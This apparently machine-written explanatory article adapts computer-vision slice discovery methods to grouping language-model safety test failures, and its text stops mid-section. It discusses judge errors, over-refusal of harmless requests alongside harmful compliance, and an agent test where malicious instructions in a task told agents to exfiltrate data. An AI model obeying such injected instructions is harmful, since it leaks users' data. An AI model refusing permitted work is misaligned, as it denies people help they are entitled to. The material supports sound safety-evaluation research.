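# Slice discovery in computer vision as a precedent for categorizing language model safety failures

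## What slice discovery is and why safety testing might use it

Slice discovery is a family of techniques for finding where a machine learning model fails. A slice is a set of examples that share an attribute, such as photographs taken at night. A slice discovery method takes a trained model and a set of labelled examples, and returns groups of examples on which the model does badly. Ideally, a person can recognise what the examples in each group have in common. Computer vision researchers developed most of these methods for image classifiers, which are programs that assign an image to a category. People who test language models for safety have a similar job, because a large test can turn up thousands of prompts that draw a bad response, and somebody has to turn them into a short list of problems.

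### The chest-drain case

The standard example comes from radiology. Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a tube called a chest drain. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined an existing classifier for a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the classifier's mistakes and noticed that collapsed lungs without a drain were unusually common among the ones it missed. He then marked each collapsed lung in the test images as having a drain or not so the team could score the two groups separately.

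The classifier's overall ROC-AUC was 0.87, in line with earlier published results. ROC-AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The score was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. An untreated collapsed lung can be fatal, but 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly described patients whom doctors had already treated and who were at almost no further risk.

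The gap alone doesn't show that the classifier used the drain as a cue. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that small untreated collapsed lungs are hard to see and that radiologists often miss them, so part of the gap may arise because these cases are harder. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) offers better evidence. It used slice discovery on chest X-rays to arrive at the drain as a hypothesis, then tested it on a known performance gap between male and female patients. That gap was significant in the ordinary data (p < 0.001) but not after the data was balanced for drains (p > 0.1). A non-significant result doesn't prove that the gap has gone, but it is what one would expect if drains caused much of it.

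Not every classifier fails this way. Seah et al. (2021), whose team included Oakden-Rayner, tested a more comprehensively trained network and found it no worse, within a margin of 0.05 AUC, in any of the subgroups they checked. But the general problem persists. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that good average accuracy concealed collapses on particular diagnoses in models that read both images and text.

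The radiologist found the drains by looking at the X-rays, which depends on what a person happens to notice. Listing the important subgroups in advance and labelling them all is more thorough, but it is slow and misses any subgroup nobody thought to list. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues therefore tried a simple clustering algorithm on the same X-rays. Drains appeared in 17% of the collapsed lungs in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster, so a program could have pointed a doctor towards the same discovery. On a second dataset, of bone and joint X-rays, the algorithm separated almost nothing of interest.

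### Defining the problem

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines a discovered slice as a set of examples on which the model underperforms and which is coherent, meaning the examples fit one concept a person can understand. "Collapsed lungs without a chest drain", for example, meets both conditions.

Underperformance has an exact form. Let X be an input, Y its correct label and h the classifier. Let ℓ be a score for which higher is better, such as accuracy, and let S equal 1 for examples inside the slice and 0 for examples outside it. The classifier underperforms on the slice if

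E[ℓ(h(X), Y) | S = 1] < E[ℓ(h(X), Y) | S = 0] − ε

In words, the model's expected score is lower inside the slice than outside it by more than a margin ε. The right margin depends on the application; Eyuboglu and colleagues used 10 points of accuracy in their experiments.

Other researchers define slices slightly differently. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, use "blindspot" for a coherent set on which a classifier does significantly worse than on the rest of the data, without specifying how much worse. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) compares the slice with the whole population, including the slice itself. This makes the gap smaller. If a slice makes up a share s of the data, its gap to the whole population is (1 − s) times its gap to the rest. The difference is small for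 a slice of 2%, but for a slice that makes up half the data, a 20-point gap shrinks to 10 points, so the slice can meet a threshold under the first definition and miss it under the second.

Coherence has no comparable formula, and it is the harder condition to meet. In the simplest example of incoherence, from Plumb and colleagues, a random handful of misclassified images has a very high error rate, but there may be no description that fits all of them. A method that looked only for errors could return many such groups.

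A slice discovery method takes two inputs, the trained classifier h and a set of labelled examples. It returns several slicing functions, each of which assigns 1 to the examples in its group and 0 to all others. The labelled examples should not come from the classifier's training data, because a modern network fits that data almost perfectly and makes few informative mistakes on it. Nobody has to mark the true slices beforehand, and some methods, including Domino, don't need access to the classifier's internals. Plumb and colleagues also ask for the groups to be ranked by importance, so that a person with limited time knows which to read first.

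To test a slice discovery method, researchers need to know which slices a model fails on, and nobody knows this for an ordinary model. They therefore build a weakness into a model on purpose, called a planted slice. In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues picked celebrity photographs so that neckties and eyeglasses mostly appeared together, then trained a model to detect neckties. The model was correct for 99.1% of people without a tie, but for only 51.9% of those who also wore glasses. They then ran Domino and computed precision-at-k, the share of the k highest-ranked examples in a discovered group that belong to the true slice. The ten highest-ranked photographs all showed someone with glasses and no tie, so precision-at-10 was 100%.

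### Embeddings and CLIP

Two photographs of the same kind of scene can differ in nearly every pixel, so grouping images requires a better measure of similarity than comparing pixels. Many slice discovery methods use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent images or text so that similar items are close together. These methods embed every image and then search for regions where errors are concentrated.

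*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, an embedding model for both images and text, trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce lists of numbers in the same space. Training rewards the encoders for matching each image with its own text rather than another image's. As a result, a photograph of a cat and the phrase "a photo of a cat" land close together, to use an example from *Generative Models* (2026). Slice discovery can therefore describe a group of images in words by finding the group's position in the space and looking for phrases nearby. Domino does this after grouping images by their embeddings, labels and predictions together.

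The choice of embedding is open to dispute. Some methods use the classifier's own internal activations, but *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that training pushes a network to ignore nuisance differences between images. A fault that comes from how a machine took the X-ray may then leave little trace in those activations. Using an outside model such as CLIP avoids this problem, but *CB-SLICE* (2026) argues that such a model has no connection to the classifier's reasoning, so its explanation of an error may be wrong. The explanation may accurately describe the images in a group without giving the reason the classifier failed on them.

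### Why a model fails on a slice

Eyuboglu and colleagues surveyed reported failures and sorted the causes into three types.

A rare slice has too few examples in the training data. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a model that detects hip fractures in X-rays. Fractures that radiologists label "cervical" made up 13% of the fractures, and the model caught 91.1% of them, against 98.1% of all fractures. To isolate the effect of rarity, the same team removed three quarters of the dolphin images from a set of everyday images. Accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.64 on dolphins, but only from 0.69 to 0.65 on marine mammals as a whole.

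A correlation slice appears when the model relies on a feature, such as the chest drain, that usually accompanies the right answer but is not part of it. A model that treats the drain as a sign of collapse is likely to miss collapsed lungs without one and raise false alarms on healthy lungs that have one.

In a noisy-label slice, the training labels are wrong more often than elsewhere in the data. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues assigned random wrong labels to a quarter of the mountain pictures in a set of everyday images, and accuracy on mountains dropped from 0.90 to 0.73.

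The list is useful but probably incomplete. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also blame features that are hard to see, and one of their results shows that rarity alone doesn't determine how well a model performs. Metal implants, which are bright and sharp-edged on an X-ray, made up only 11% of the abnormal cases in the bone and joint X-rays, yet the model detected them better than the average abnormality (AUC 0.98 against 0.91).

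### From images to prompts

In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) apply slice discovery to text almost unchanged. They use a language model's internal representations to find groups of online comments that share a pattern relevant to errors in toxicity detection. Comments that mention women or Christians were easy to identify after a few hundred human annotations. Comments grouped by readers' reactions, such as disagreement or sadness, were much harder to identify, perhaps because they share no vocabulary. But toxicity detection is still a classification task, so the model's answer can be checked against each comment's label of toxic or not toxic.

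In a safety test of a chatbot, the prompt takes the place of the image, and the response, which may run to several pages, takes the place of the predicted class. No label can settle whether such a response is right, so a judge, which may be a person, a program or another language model, has to read it. The judge's verdict replaces the comparison with a label, and the inequality above can stay as it is if ℓ is 1 when the judge accepts a response and 0 when it does not. But ℓ is harder to trust. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025), which looks for slices in ordinary text generation, considers the line between correct and incorrect so unclear there that it compares two models with each other instead. Safety testers can't easily do the same, because two models may share a failure. And if a judge consistently misreads one kind of prompt, a discovery method will return that kind of prompt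 as a weakness of the model.

The verdict also has to cover two opposite failures, complying with a harmful request and refusing a harmless one (over-refusal). In the judge instructions of *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), a refusal counts as correct when the prompt is harmful and as an error when it is benign. *PsychoSafe* (2026) notes that if only harmful compliance counted as a failure, a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. It also reports that a safety-minded prompt raised one model's refusals of unsafe requests from 59.0% to 78.5%, but raised its refusals of safe ones from 13.2% to 24.0%. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) analyses both failures together because of this tradeoff.

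Current models show both over-refusal and undesirable answers to harmful requests. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cyber-related coding tests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also over-refused more. In September it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

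The two failures resemble the X-ray classifier's false negatives and false positives, and they may have similar causes. A model that refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer program looks like a case of a correlation slice, with the model relying on the word "kill" as the classifier relied on the drain. This is only an analogy until someone tests it, for instance by replacing "kill" with another word that keeps the meaning of the request the same.

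Developers can do more with a description of what failures have in common than with a list of failing prompts. Eyuboglu and colleagues give an example in which a standard image model that had to identify cars made 155 mistakes on 50,000 images. Scrolling through all 155 to find trends is slow and difficult. Domino, their slice discovery method, found groups that included car interiors, vintage trucks, racecars and police vehicles, along with at least one group that made no sense. A category such as "car interiors" helps developers decide which images to collect and predict mistakes on photographs that nobody has tried yet.

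The same holds for prompts. Zhang and colleagues observe that a single error is often part of a wider pattern, and that sorting error reports into meaningful groups by hand takes a lot of work. A developer who trains a model to refuse one harmful prompt may not fix its responses to similar prompts, and will not know this unless someone has described what those prompts have in common. With that description, the developer can also write new prompts of the same kind and measure how often the model fails on them.

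Researchers have already begun to group language model failures automatically. *FailureScope* (2026) sorted test tasks into 25 clusters, mainly by which models failed on them. The clusters cut across existing benchmarks and were more coherent than chance would explain, but their silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how cleanly groups separate, was only 0.119.

Slice discovery is similar enough to safety testing to be worth trying on language models, but it may fail because the two settings differ. Vision researchers could usually rely on a label for every image and an embedding that reflects what the image shows. A safety tester instead has a judge's opinion and a prompt whose subject may have little to do with why the model failed. Which parts of the image procedure still work under these conditions is an open question.

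## Collecting and labelling passes and failures

Before safety testers can look for slices, they need a set of prompts with a verdict on the model's response to each. Red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, may keep only the attacks that worked. Those attacks show how the model can fail, but identifying which kinds of prompt it handles badly also requires the passes.

### Why the passes matter

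Because underperformance is a comparison, the labelled dataset that Eyuboglu and colleagues feed into slice discovery includes the examples that the classifier got right.

Without the passes, a team can't tell how often a type of prompt causes failures. Suppose it has collected 1,000 failures, and 300 of them use role-play, meaning that the prompt asks the model to answer as a fictional character. Those 300 failures could come from 600 role-play prompts, a failure rate of 50%, or from 10,000, a failure rate of 3%.

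The prompts without role-play matter too. Say the team tried 20,000 prompts altogether, so that the other 700 failures came from prompts without role-play. If 600 prompts used role-play, the model failed on 3.6% of the remaining 19,400, and role-play is a severe weakness. If 10,000 prompts used role-play, the model failed on 7% of the other 10,000, so it actually did better on role-play than on everything else. Bayes' rule gives the general relationship:

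P(failure | role-play) = P(role-play | failure) × P(failure) / P(role-play)

The collected failures supply only the first term on the right, which is 30%. The other two terms depend on how many prompts the team tried.

Published breakdowns of failures need the same care. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In 93.7% of DeepSeek-R1's unsafe answers, the reasoning first identified the risk and then overrode it. This doesn't show that the model is more likely to fail once it has identified a risk. If its reasoning identified the risk in, say, 97% of all the prompts, then the model failed less often when it identified the risk than when it didn't. Shares of failures also add up to 100% however many failures there are, so halving the failures in every category would leave the percentages unchanged.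 Mao and colleagues began with a sample of 2,000 prompts, passes included, so they had the data to compute rates as well as shares.

The passes and the failures should come from the same source. If the failures come from red-teamers and the passes from ordinary users, a discovery method will mostly find differences between red-teamers and users. Some attacks produce an enormous number of passes. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automatic safety judges, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. To limit storage, a team could keep a random 1% of the passes, record that fraction and count each pass it kept as a hundred.

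### How a judge's errors become a category

Image labels are fixed in advance, so even a wrong label is the same for every classifier. A judge labels a language model's response after reading it, so the judge's mistakes may depend on the topic of the prompt, the style of the response or the model that wrote it.

Suppose a model fails on 5% of prompts of every kind. The judge catches all of these failures, but it also flags 1% of the harmless responses on most prompts, and 20% of them on prompts for crime stories, because the stories contain violence. The measured failure rate is then about 6% on most prompts and 24% on crime stories. A slice discovery method will report crime stories as a weakness, even though the model is no worse at them than at anything else. The result will look convincing because the group has a high measured failure rate and "requests for crime stories" describes it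 accurately. If the judge flagged the same share of harmless responses on every kind of prompt, the measured rate would rise everywhere and no group would stand out.

The reverse can happen too. A judge that misses failures on one kind of prompt can hide a real weakness.

The crime-story category resembles a noisy-label slice, but wrong training labels make a classifier worse, whereas a judge's wrong verdicts affect the model only if its developers train it on them. If they do, the model may start refusing to write crime stories, which would be a real failure.

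*FailureScope* reports a test of AI agents. It is a preprint by a single author, whose affiliations include the evaluation company Patronus AI, and its result is tentative until someone else repeats it. In each of 630 runs, a language model worked through a software task whose final stage included a malicious instruction to send data elsewhere. A language-model judge decided whether the attack had succeeded. The isolated environment in which the agent worked also showed whether it had actually run a network command.

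In one of the three classes of attack, the judge labelled 100% of the runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as successful, 73% with GPT-5.4 and 96% with GPT-5.4-mini. The true success rate was 0% for all three models, over 210 runs. The judge had counted it as success when the agents wrote out the malicious script as a dry run or in pseudocode without executing it. A tester who relied on the judge would have listed this attack as a serious weakness of all three models.

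The judge can also err in the opposite direction. In another class of attack, which spread the harmful action over several steps, the judge reported no successes against Sonnet 4.6, although the agent had run network commands in 9 of its 30 runs. No fixed correction to the judge's figures would repair both errors.

*FailureScope* grouped the judge's false successes separately because its clustering used both the real success rate and the judge's. By the judge's rate alone, the false successes (73% to 100%) look much like the cases where the GPT models really did carry out the attack (66% to 96%). An ordinary chat has no record of commands to check the judge against, so testers have to compare the judge's verdicts with people's instead.

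### How well judges agree with people

Judges agree closely with people on broad samples of responses. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, had two people label 300 responses in ten languages, and their judge gave the same verdict on 93.2% to 96.6% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.80 to 0.83. *Scenes as an Attack Surface* (2026) reports 94% agreement on 50 responses, though the judge found slightly fewer failures than people did (72% against 78%). In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two judges agreed with three people on 80 samples at least as well as the people agreed with one another.

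A judge can agree with people on most responses and still be wrong about many of those it labels failures. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), people checked 185 responses to harmful requests, and the main judge agreed with them about safety on 178, or 96%. Six of its seven errors were false alarms. These figures and the reported kappa of 0.78 imply that people found 15 unsafe responses while the judge flagged 20, so 6 of the 20 responses it flagged, or 30%, were false alarms. The 30% is a rough estimate from small numbers, but a team looking for failure categories would be working from those 20 responses and might never look at the easy refusals that raised agreement to 96%.

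*A Coin Flip for Safety* concentrates on flagged responses, and its results are much worse. The researchers attacked four open-weight models and kept only the responses that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these. The paper counts 1,437 as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, although it prints the percentages beside those counts the wrong way round. The researchers tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, so guessing would score 50%. When the attack was just a direct harmful request, one judge was right on 45% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

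These results are compatible with the agreement of over 90% found elsewhere, because a broad sample contains many plain refusals, which are easy to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* removed most of these and then balanced what was left. Its figures probably overstate how often judges err in a typical test, but they are a better guide to how far to trust a set of attacks reported as successful. They don't measure how many failures the first judge missed, since people labelled none of the responses it had passed.

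Adding more judges doesn't reliably solve the problem. On several requests in the same audit, the judges were almost unanimous and consistently disagreed with the human labels.

### Where the disagreements fall

Judges' errors matter most to slice discovery if they are concentrated in certain kinds of prompt, and some evidence suggests they are. In *IndicSafe* (2026), which tests models in South Asian languages, people reviewed a 5% sample of the judge's verdicts. Agreement (kappa) was 0.71 for harmful instructions but 0.56 for tricky or ambiguous prompts.

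Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave the same responses to six judges. The judges were more reliable on overt harms such as violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Unlike the other five, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice responses as unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. "Financial advice" could easily become a failure category with Haiku as the judge, but might never appear with a different one. The study has no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right.

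Other comparisons also found that judges disagree. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), kappa between pairs of safety judges ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, and each judge was more sensitive to certain subcategories of harm. In *MultiBreak* (2026), the attack success rates measured by two judges differed by about 30% on two of the models. Even judges that agree on what is harmful may disagree about categories. Three judges in *Lumen-bench* (2026) agreed on whether a response was harmful in 95.2% to 97.5% of cases, but differed on how many of the 607 responses showed a "say-do gap", a mismatch between what a model says and what it does.

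Some verdicts are neither pass nor failure, and these also cluster. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4o judged 311 responses to Swahili prompts and marked 129 as unsafe and 94 as invalid. It marked no English responses as invalid. The Swahili failure rate is 41% if the invalid responses count as passes and 59% if the tester excludes them. Swahili is a weakness either way, since the English rate was 3%, but this choice could create or hide a smaller gap.

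People also disagree about labels. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test for harms to disabled people, annotators disagreed on 27.2% of 525 cases. Agreement was highest on physical harm and stereotyping, and close to chance on responses that express pity (kappa 0.09). A more accurate judge can't fix this, because people don't agree on the correct labels, so the failure rate for such a category depends on whose labels the tester uses.

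Odd clusters of failures are not always the judge's fault. Zhang, Patel and colleagues looked for prompts that were unusually hard for models in a particular language, after allowing for the general difficulty of the prompt and the language. These prompts were only weakly associated with disagreement between judges. However, some of the extreme cases came from severe mistranslations, so a faulty prompt can make a model seem weak in a language even when the judge is right.

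### Responses that vary

An image classifier normally gives the same answer every time it sees the same image. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Each prompt therefore has a failure probability q rather than a fixed result.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each on four fairly small models. The verdict changed at least once on 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority verdict of all 20 runs 92.5% of the time, and ten runs matched it 97.8% of the time. The instability was worst on requests for copyrighted material. On 89.3% of those, fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed. Larger models may well behave differently.

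Part of this variation comes from the judge. One of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B, produced identical text across five runs on 154 prompts, and the judge still gave mixed verdicts on 9 of those prompts.

Recording only whether a prompt "failed at least once" can be misleading when some prompts are tried more often than others. If a prompt has failure probability q, the chance of at least one failure in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 5%, that is 5% for one try, 40% for ten and over 99% for a hundred. If red-teamers try each role-play prompt a hundred times and every other prompt once, nearly all the role-play prompts will have failed at least once, compared with about 5% of the others, even if q is 5% for every prompt.

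Whether to repeat prompts depends on what the tester wants to know. Suppose they draw m prompts at random from a slice and run each one r times. The estimated failure rate of the slice has variance (V + W/r)/m, where q is a prompt's probability of failure, V is the variance of q between prompts, and W is the average of q(1 − q). For a fixed budget of N = m × r runs, this equals (rV + W)/N, which grows with r. The best way to estimate the slice's failure rate is therefore to run N different prompts once each.

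But grouping prompts by how models respond to them requires a decent estimate of q for each prompt, which takes repeated sampling. Zhang, Patel and colleagues simulated responses in which a single underlying factor determined how safe a model was. The main pattern in the data accounted for only 24% of the variance with one sample per prompt, but 73% with ten, and they used ten in their own experiment.

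### Severity

Classification benchmarks often count every mistake equally, but safety testers should weigh mistakes by severity, as doctors do. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people rated responses from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A 3 meant partial compliance, such as some relevant information with heavy caveats, and scores of 3 or higher counted as harmful.

Where the line between pass and failure is drawn can change the results a great deal. In Larsen's test, one judge labelled 83.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses as refusals, 5.9% as compliance and 10.9% as partial compliance. The failure rate is 5.9% if partial compliance counts as a pass and 16.8% if it counts as a failure. If the partial answers are mostly about one topic, this choice could determine whether that topic becomes a failure category.

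A compliance scale also leaves out how much damage an answer could do. Full compliance would score 5 whether the request was for an insult or for help with a weapon. Even instructions that wouldn't work can count as harmful on this scale, because the labellers rated the model's willingness to help.

In the formula for underperformance, a tester can replace pass and fail with a score that reflects severity. The tester then has to decide how many trivial failures are as bad as one grave one, which no algorithm can decide for them. Relying on the order of the scores may be safer than relying on the scores themselves. The four annotators in *DisaBench* ranked categories of prompt by harmfulness almost identically, but their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4.

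### What to record for each prompt

A tester who wants to run slice discovery later should keep at least the following:

- The prompt, where it came from and whether the request was harmful or harmless. If the team discarded some passes, it should also record what fraction it kept.
- The model version and its settings, including the one that controls randomness.
- The number of times the team ran the prompt, and the full text of each response it kept, including the passes.
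- Every judge's verdict on every response, together with the judge's version and instructions. "Invalid" and "unclear" should stay as separate verdicts.
- How fully the model complied, and separately how much harm the answer could do.
- Any evidence that doesn't depend on the judge, such as a log of the commands an agent ran. People should also label a random sample of responses, and that sample has to include some that the judge passed, since otherwise nobody will find the failures it missed.

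## Grouping images on which a classifier fails

Once every example has a label, a slice discovery method groups the examples. Ordinary clustering groups similar images whether or not the classifier gets them right, so a useful method has to use both similarity and error. Domino does this with a single statistical model, and several other methods do it in simpler ways that sometimes work better.

### Embedding the images

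Domino first computes a CLIP embedding for each image. These embeddings don't depend on the classifier, so two photographs of vintage trucks have similar embeddings even if the classifier recognised one and missed the other.

CLIP was trained on images from the web, so it probably represents X-rays and other specialist images poorly. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore trained similar models on medical data, one on 89,651 chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports and another on 6,254 recordings of brain activity (EEG) paired with neurologists' reports.

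If an embedding has more than 256 numbers, Domino reduces it to 128 using principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the images differ most and drops the rest. This makes the next step much faster but could lose a trait that only a few images have, since a rare trait adds little to the overall variation.

### The mixture model

Domino's second step fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of overlapping groups. For each group, the model estimates its share of the data, its centre and spread in the embedding space, how often each true label occurs, and how often the classifier makes each prediction. For a classifier that detects cars, one group might be centred on photographs of dashboards, with 95% of its images labelled "car" but only 10% predicted to be cars. This would show that the classifier usually fails to recognise car interiors.

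Fitting the model means choosing the profiles that make the observed data as probable as possible. Write zᵢ for the embedding of image i, yᵢ for its true label, ŷᵢ for the classifier's prediction and Sⱼ for membership of group j. Domino looks for the set of profiles φ that maximises the log-likelihood

L(φ) = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

The inner sum runs over the groups, because nobody knows which group an image belongs to. The outer sum runs over the images. The four factors do different jobs:

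- P(Sⱼ) is the group's share of the data, so a large group starts with a stronger claim on any image.
- P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) is high when the image lies close to the group's centre. This factor makes the groups coherent, provided that the embedding reflects what people see in the images.
- P(yᵢ | Sⱼ) is high when the image's true label is common in the group.
- P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ) is high when the classifier's prediction for the image is common in the group. Together with the label factor, it draws images with the same kind of error into the same group.

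The exponent γ sets how much the label and the prediction affect the grouping. At γ = 0 both factors equal 1, which leaves ordinary clustering by appearance. As γ grows, the groups become more like the cells of a confusion matrix, the table that sorts examples by true label and prediction. For the car detector, the four cells are cars recognised, cars missed, other things mistaken for cars, and other things correctly rejected. Raising γ therefore favours groups with many errors but may make them less coherent.

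Domino fits the profiles by expectation-maximization. The profiles and the group memberships would each be easy to calculate from the other, but neither is known at the start, so the algorithm makes a rough guess and then alternates between two steps. In the expectation step, it uses the current profiles to estimate the probability that each image belongs to each group, say 80% for one and 20% for another. In the maximization step, it recalculates each group's profile from the images, counting an image with a 20% probability of belonging to that group as a fifth of an image. It repeats the two steps until little changes. No round can lower the log-likelihood, but the algorithm may settle on a worse solution than the best one, so the result depends on the initial guess.

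### A worked assignment

Suppose there are two groups, A and B, with equal shares of the data. For one image, the embedding density is 0.3 under A and 0.2 under B, so the image looks somewhat more like the images in A. The classifier's prediction for it has probability 0.1 under A and 0.6 under B. The true label is equally probable under both. The equal group sizes and label probabilities cancel, leaving

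A's share = (0.3 × 0.1^γ) / (0.3 × 0.1^γ + 0.2 × 0.6^γ)

At γ = 0 the prediction has no influence, and A's share of the image is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. At γ = 1, A's share falls to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.12) = 0.2. The image still looks more like A, but most of it is now assigned to B, because the classifier's behaviour on this image is more typical of B.

Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10 in their experiments. In this small example, that would cut A's share to about one in 40 million. Appearance counts for much more in a real embedding, which has many numbers, because small differences in probability multiply. If each of 128 numbers were 10% more probable under A, the whole embedding would be about 200,000 times more probable under A. At γ = 1, a prediction six times more probable under B would make almost no difference. At γ = 10, that factor of six becomes 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, which is enough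 to assign the image to B.

No single value of γ can therefore suit every embedding. In their walkthrough, Eyuboglu and colleagues used 40 for the car detector and 20 for the necktie detector. They advise users to lower γ if the groups look incoherent and raise it if they contain too few errors. Plumb and colleagues tried several values on 20 models with planted slices in artificial images of simple shapes. Domino's discovery rate, the share of a model's true slices that its output covers, was 48% at γ = 5, 72% at 10, 70% at 15 and 60% at 20. Users who have no planted slices to score against must judge the groups by eye.

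### Starting the groups and choosing which to keep

Mixture models are commonly initialized by running a simple clustering algorithm on the embeddings. Eyuboglu and colleagues tried this and got groups that mixed errors with correct predictions, so they start from the confusion matrix instead. Domino models 25 groups by default and assigns each to a cell of the matrix, so with four cells, every cell gets at least six groups. Random noise makes the groups in a cell slightly different, and expectation-maximization can then fit them to different kinds of image.

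Most of the 25 groups will contain images that the classifier handles well. Domino scores each group by taking the absolute difference between each class's frequency among the true labels and among the predictions, and adding these up over all classes. It keeps the groups with the highest scores. In the dashboard group above, 95% of the images are labelled "car" and 10% are predicted to be cars, so the score is 0.85 + 0.85 = 1.7, out of a maximum of 2.

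This score can miss a group with many errors. If half the images in a group show cars, half show something else, and the classifier is wrong about every one, then half the labels and half the predictions are "car". The score is therefore zero, and Domino would discard the group despite its 100% error rate. Starting from the confusion matrix makes such groups less likely because it separates missed cars from false alarms.

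A simpler design would append the classifier's loss on each image to that image's embedding and then run standard clustering. The loss is the penalty used in training, and it is largest when the classifier is confident and wrong. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this design often failed, probably because one number has little influence among so many others. The loss also doesn't distinguish a missed car from a false alarm. A developer would want to know which error occurred, because fixing missed cars takes more photographs of unusual cars, while fixing false alarms takes more photographs of things that resemble cars.

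### Predicting the errors

*Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) presents a way to correct a classifier without seeing inside it. The method trains a simpler model, called an auditor, to predict the classifier's residual f(x) − y(x), where f(x) is the classifier's predicted probability and y(x) is the true answer, 0 or 1. If the auditor can predict the residual on fresh data, the errors are systematic. The algorithm adjusts the classifier's predictions accordingly and runs the auditor again to look for any remaining pattern.

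The auditor can be a decision tree or a ridge regression, which is a linear model that discourages large coefficients. A linear auditor ranks images along one direction in the embedding space and groups those far enough along it, so the group may not be a compact cluster. Kim and colleagues represented each image with an autoencoder, a network that learns without labels to compress and reconstruct images. In their tests on detecting gender in photographs, this representation worked better than the classifier's internal representation.

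*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) presents Barlow, which also predicts errors, but with rules that a person can read. Barlow takes its features from a separate network trained to withstand small malicious changes to an image, whose individual features are easier to visualise than those of an ordinary network. For each class, it keeps the 20 features most informative about whether the classifier fails, then fits a decision tree that sorts images into groups using at most three tests per image.

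In the paper's example, the classifier got 31% of purse images wrong. Barlow split the purses by a single feature, which the visualisations showed to be a buckle. The error rate was 42% where the feature was weak, and that group contained 64% of the mistakes on purses. These figures imply an error rate of about 21% on the remaining purses. Barlow can define a group by something missing, which may be hard for a clustering method because purses without buckles needn't resemble one another. The images of collapsed lungs without chest drains are another such group.

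Singla and colleagues found this pattern in the classifier's training data, on which it still made many mistakes. They used the training data because it had about 1,300 images per class, while the validation set had only 50. They stress that the features correlate with failure and that a person has to judge whether the features cause it.

### Clustering inside the classifier

In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) present GEORGE, a method that uses the activations of the classifier's final layer before the output. They justify this choice by pointing out that the classifier's prediction depends only on these activations. If two subclasses of a class had exactly the same distribution of activations, the classifier would perform equally well on both. So if it does worse on one of them, their distributions must differ, and a larger gap in accuracy means that the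 subclasses are easier to separate.

The argument is sound, but its conclusion is too weak to ensure that a clustering algorithm will work. Two subclasses can differ in how close they lie to the classifier's decision boundary without forming separate clusters. The difference may also show only that one subclass is harder to classify, not what its images have in common.

GEORGE first reduces the activations to very few dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep neighbouring points together. It then clusters each class separately and chooses the number of clusters by silhouette score. Standard clustering often missed small clusters, which are frequently rare subclasses with poor accuracy, so Sohoni and colleagues split the data more finely and filtered out clusters that looked spurious. Finally, GEORGE trains a new classifier to do well on the cluster where it performs worst.

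In photographs of skin lesions, GEORGE found a useful subgroup without being given labels for it. Almost half the benign images contained a brightly coloured patch, which made them very easy to classify. In 70% of runs, GEORGE also divided the images without a patch. In one of the resulting clusters, at least 77% of the images showed lesions that had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The classifier did worse on these harder cases than it did overall.

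Other clusters were much less pure. The best cluster for photographs of water birds on land contained 91% of them, but they made up only 19% of the cluster. That is well above their 5% share of all the water bird photographs, and it was enough to help with retraining. A person scrolling through the cluster would still struggle to see what it was meant to capture.

### Searching for one bad region

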